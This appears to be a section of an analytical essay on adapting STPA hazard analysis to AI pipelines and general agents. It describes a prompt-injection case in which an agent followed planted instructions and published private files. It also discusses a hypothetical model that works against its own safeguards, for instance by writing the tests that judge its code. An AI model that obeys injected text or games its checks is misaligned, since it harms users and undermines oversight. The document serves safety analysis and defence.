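A model whose only job is to copy a drug and a dose out of a transcript can have a clear requirement, even if nobody can prove that it will always meet it. Dobbe's claim that large language models are "unsafe by design", partly because it is so difficult to impose reasonable safety requirements on them, therefore seems too broad. Doshi and colleagues restrict their method to agents with one narrow task because they doubt that anyone can write precise safety requirements for a general-purpose agent.

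When nobody has written down what a model should do, its behaviour depends on decisions made during training, so an analyst can look there for causes. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Yi Qi and colleagues found that 29 of the 31 studies they surveyed had modelled only the system in operation. Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for preparing data and for training, evaluating and deploying the model. They tried it on an emergency brake for cars, trained by reinforcement learning. One unsafe control action in their analysis is a developer providing a reward function that leaves out a secondary goal, which can lead the brake to learn to give wrong commands.

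Qi and colleagues claim that the original STPA can't find causes that arise during development. The analyses they surveyed did miss these causes, but the method can find them. Leveson's hierarchy has a separate side for development, which most analysts had not used.

### Control actions can be listed

In step 3 of STPA, the analyst goes through a list of commands. This list is short for a brake, but there is no complete list for an agent that writes text or code.

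Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *ARGOS* for household robots that take spoken or written instructions. Standard hazard analysis starts from a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", but a user can ask for almost anything. ARGOS therefore starts from the instruction. Given "deliver hot soup while a child is playing", it picks out the important elements and looks each one up in a set of expert-written rules. The rules link "child" to sudden, unpredictable sideways movement and "delivery" to the need to keep the load stable. A language model then works out how these attributes could interact.

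In this case the child runs in front of the robot, the robot brakes hard, and the soup spills and scalds the child. The robot should brake when someone gets in its way, so this is a component interaction hazard. ARGOS then writes a requirement that a robot carrying something hot must limit how sharply it brakes.

From 48 starting scenarios, ARGOS produced 365 hazard scenarios. Human evaluators and a language model both rated its output above that of two simpler ways of prompting a model. But nobody counted the hazards it missed, and the finite list has not gone away. It has moved from the robot's functions to the experts' rules, so an object without a matching rule adds nothing to the analysis. Combinations also multiply quickly. Ten risk factors, taken one, two or three at a time, give

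10 + 45 + 120 = 175

combinations to examine. The braking requirement needs more analysis too, because gentler braking protects the child from the soup but makes a collision more likely. Moving slowly whenever the robot carries something hot might avoid that choice.

For software agents, an analyst can list the tools instead of everything the agent might write. Doshi and colleagues' calendar agent has three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. The analyst can apply the four types of unsafe control action to each. This reduces the number of actions to analyze, but the text of the email is still open-ended. In their example that text leaks the diagnosis, so they also want labels on the data.

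The approach works less well as the tools become more powerful. If one tool runs any code the agent writes, the list has a single entry, "run code", and that code could send the same email by another route. Engineers then have to restrict what the code can reach, for example by running it on a machine with no network connection.

### The process model can be inspected

Thomas's quick test of a design is whether a controller has every variable it needs to avoid an unsafe action. An engineer can check this for the clinic's orchestrating program by reading its code. A neural network has no list of named variables, and researchers can recover only part of what it represents. Asking a language model what it believes is not a safe substitute, as Anthropic found when it came to regret its claims about what its models had believed during the 2026 test incidents.

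DeepSTPA tries to analyse the inside of a network by drawing its layers as separate parts of the control structure. For the emergency brake, one entry is a layer that takes in too much of the image at a time or skips too far between positions, and so extracts too little information. Another is a gap between the network's estimate of the best action's value and the true value. Qi and colleagues trace this gap to causes such as poor generalisation and too few rewards during training. They recommend remedies including more varied training data and extra reward signals.

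These are sensible checks, but they are general advice for training a network, not enforceable constraints on this brake. The layers also fail Leveson and Thomas's test for a controller, because a layer transforms numbers and doesn't make decisions in pursuit of a goal. The developer chooses the size of a layer's window, so that choice belongs with the training loops. Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as "comprehensive" and STPA as "partial" at finding hazards and causes, but they rate DeepSTPA as slower and harder. They made this comparison themselves and didn't count how many real hazards either method found.

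Engineers can learn something about a component's process model by comparing its outputs on different inputs. They could give the clinic's order writer pairs of records that differ in one respect, such as "300 mg per day" and "300 mg each time". If it writes the same order for both, it is ignoring that distinction. If the orders differ correctly, it is using the distinction in those examples, but it may not do so when a record is worded differently.

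Another option is to keep the important variables outside the network. Dobbe expects AI models to fail and wants analysts to focus on the safeguards around them. He applies the four conditions for control to software, staff and institutions together, and adds that a person who supervises an AI system needs a model of how it behaves.

Dobbe's example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. They had used a risk classification system to help choose whom to investigate. Dobbe argues that their model of the process should have included what a false accusation would do to a family's finances and health. Officials could have added this without knowing how the software worked internally.

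This repair works when ordinary software or a person can obtain the variable independently, as when a program multiplies the dose by the number of doses per day. The repair is harder when only a learned model can supply the variable, such as whether the object ahead is a pedestrian. An independent check then needs its own sensors and its own way of recognising objects, which is roughly what the disabled Volvo system would have provided at Tempe.

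### Commands and data travel separately

In a control structure, commands and feedback have separate arrows. A thermometer can report a wrong temperature, but it can't send the boiler a shutdown command. A language model receives its instructions and its information as text in the same prompt, so it can treat information as an instruction.

Doshi and colleagues explain that agent software often adds each tool's output to the text the model works from, where it can affect everything the model does next. They cite a case on GitHub in which an agent read instructions someone had planted, then opened private files and published their contents. In a control diagram the planted text would be feedback, but it worked as a command from someone with no authority over the agent.

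This can also happen without an attacker. Suppose a patient tells the doctor, "My sister's doctor told her to double it." The transcriber writes this down accurately, and the extractor doubles the patient's dose. An analyst can look for such cases by giving every arrow that brings text into a model a loss scenario in which the text contains something that resembles an instruction. A hazard analysis tool also needs this check. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* includes among its hazards a tampered system description that steers the tool's analysis.

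The proposed repairs limit what can happen when the model confuses the channels, but they don't separate the channels again. Doshi and colleagues' outside check on tool calls would also use a label for whether a source is trusted, and would treat information the agent derives from private data as at least as private as the original.

That rule blocks too much if it is applied strictly, because once the agent has read one private appointment, everything it writes afterwards might depend on it, including "the meeting is now at 3 pm". Some systems therefore pass the label on only when the private data seems to have influenced the new text, but that judgement can be wrong.

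Someone also has to supply the labels. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, makes them optional and advises developers to treat tools as untrusted. Doshi and colleagues would make them compulsory. A company can probably trust labels on tools it built itself, but for tools from an open market it would need certification or a list of approved suppliers. Labels also wouldn't have caught the doubled dose, because the patient's words and the doctor's came through the same trusted transcript.

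### The control structure stays the same

An analysis describes one arrangement of controllers, but AI pipelines change often because suppliers replace models, engineers add tools, and some agents can create other agents.

A new model behind the same interface affects less of the analysis than it might seem. The losses and hazards stay the same. So do most unsafe control actions, because their contexts describe the state of the world and not how the controller makes its decision. It is unsafe for the clinic's checker to approve a tripled dose whichever model does the checking. The explanations in step 4 do have to be looked at again, because a new model may make different mistakes. A sensible rule is to go back to the earliest step that the change affects:

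| Change | Where to restart |
|---|---|
| A new model version with the same inputs, outputs and permissions | Step 4, and all tests of the model |
| A new tool, permission or source of information | Step 2, because the new connection may create new commands |
| A new kind of user, patient or task | Step 1, because the losses and hazards may differ |
| An agent creates another agent | Step 2, but nobody can do this by hand each time |

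Carlucci and colleagues write two constraints for the first kind of change. The safeguards must always match or exceed the model's abilities. If they fall short, the system must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. These constraints are clear, but they depend on knowing what the new model can do, and a company's staff may start using a model before its tests are complete.

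Automation can make an analysis less work to repeat. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* records the exact model, settings and instructions behind each run, along with a digital fingerprint of the system description that no longer matches if someone later changes the description. The clinic could keep a similar record of every model in its pipeline and stop automatic approvals when one changes, but this works only if the supplier gives each new version a new name.

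Another problem is that repeating the analysis with a different language model may change the list of hazards even when the system has not changed. The same tool analysed its own design with two pairs of models. The stronger pair recovered 18 of the tool's 21 principles about the content of an analysis and all eight about governing the tool, while the weaker pair recovered 12 and three. These numbers are rough because the scoring relied on patterns of words.

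Some changes happen without a new version being released, because people adapt how they work. Dobbe recommends audits, incident investigations and reporting systems to detect these changes. He warns that people may behave differently when they expect an audit, and may not report problems if they fear blame.

Agents that create agents are a harder case. If one agent creates three, and each new agent creates three more, four rounds give

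1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121

agents, possibly within minutes. One repair is to treat "create an agent" as a control action and analyse it in advance. Designers could limit the number of agents, give each new one no permissions that its creator lacks, and make sure that stopping the creator stops them all. The analyst could then draw a single box for any created agent and assume the worst about it. A single box would still miss hazards that come from the created agents' effects on each other, such as two agents that each undo the other's work.

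### Controllers do not work against the constraints

STPA doesn't assume that everyone in a system acts in good faith. A command can be unsafe whether it comes from a mistake or malice, and the variant *STPA-Sec* looks for intentional causes as well as accidental ones. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in intent, so one fix may prevent both.

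They tested the variant in a wargame about a swarm of drones guarding a military base. One person supervised the swarm through an AI agent. The defending team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose protections. The attackers used a modified version and had incomplete knowledge of the system. Both teams identified the same four kinds of loss, but the defenders missed one hazard that the attackers found, a drone that nobody can control.

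The attackers devised 21 attacks. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of them, and ten were at least partly successful. Disguising intruders as friendly troops failed because the drones recognised friendly troops by special tags. A decoy attack succeeded without requiring any part of a drone to malfunction. The drones left their planned route to investigate anything ambiguous, so the attackers could draw them away from the real threat.

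Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks. That may be true, but these defenders missed about half of the attacks, and no team defended the same swarm with another method for comparison. Some outcomes, such as whether patterned patches would hide a person from the drones' cameras, were also uncertain without a practical test.

Attackers also change what counts as a good safeguard, because they can keep trying. If a filter stops 99 per cent of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

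1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

An attacker who learns from each failure should do better. Doshi and colleagues therefore prefer fixed rules that block an unsafe action to models that usually detect it. Such rules protect only against actions that someone thought to list.

The attackers in the wargame were outside the system, but an AI model that worked against its own constraints would be a controller inside it, with authority and access to some of the feedback. A coding agent, for example, may write the tests and explanations that people use to judge its code. STPA can represent this as a loss scenario in which the controller has correct information and gives an unsafe command anyway. But the analyst can't assume that the model's errors will be spread evenly across the safeguards. If each of three safeguards misses one accidental error in ten, a model that can identify the errors all three miss could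 produce one of those every time.

For such a model, engineers should count only the constraints enforced by something outside the model's control. FRAM doesn't help here because it assumes good faith. Barrett and colleagues say that their STPA framework is not meant to solve alignment, and that there can be no evidence yet on whether it would work for AI systems far more capable than today's.

### Narrow pipelines and general agents

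Much of the disagreement about whether STPA transfers comes from people having different systems in mind. The table compares a pipeline like the clinic's, which has fixed models and few commands, to a general agent that can run code, send messages and create other agents. "Repairable" means someone has proposed a workable remedy, whether or not anyone has shown that it is enough.

| Assumption | Fixed, narrow pipeline | General agent |
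|---|---|---|
| Components have specifications | Repairable: define each use and its constraints, though tests can't prove that a model obeys them | Open: the range of uses is too wide for precise requirements |
| Control actions can be listed | Holding: "approve", "flag" and "send order" cover the important commands | Open: "run code" can mean almost anything |
| The process model can be inspected | Repairable: ordinary software can hold and check the main variables | Open: much of what matters exists only inside the network |
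| Commands and data travel separately | Repairable: outside checks can limit the effect of a confused model | Repairable only where tools are restricted and labels are trustworthy |
| The control structure stays the same | Holding until someone changes a model, tool or use | Open: limits on creating agents help, but the agents' effects on each other remain hard to predict |
| Controllers do not work against the constraints | Repairable: a model with few commands can do little that outside checks don't cover | Open: a model could learn which safeguards to avoid |
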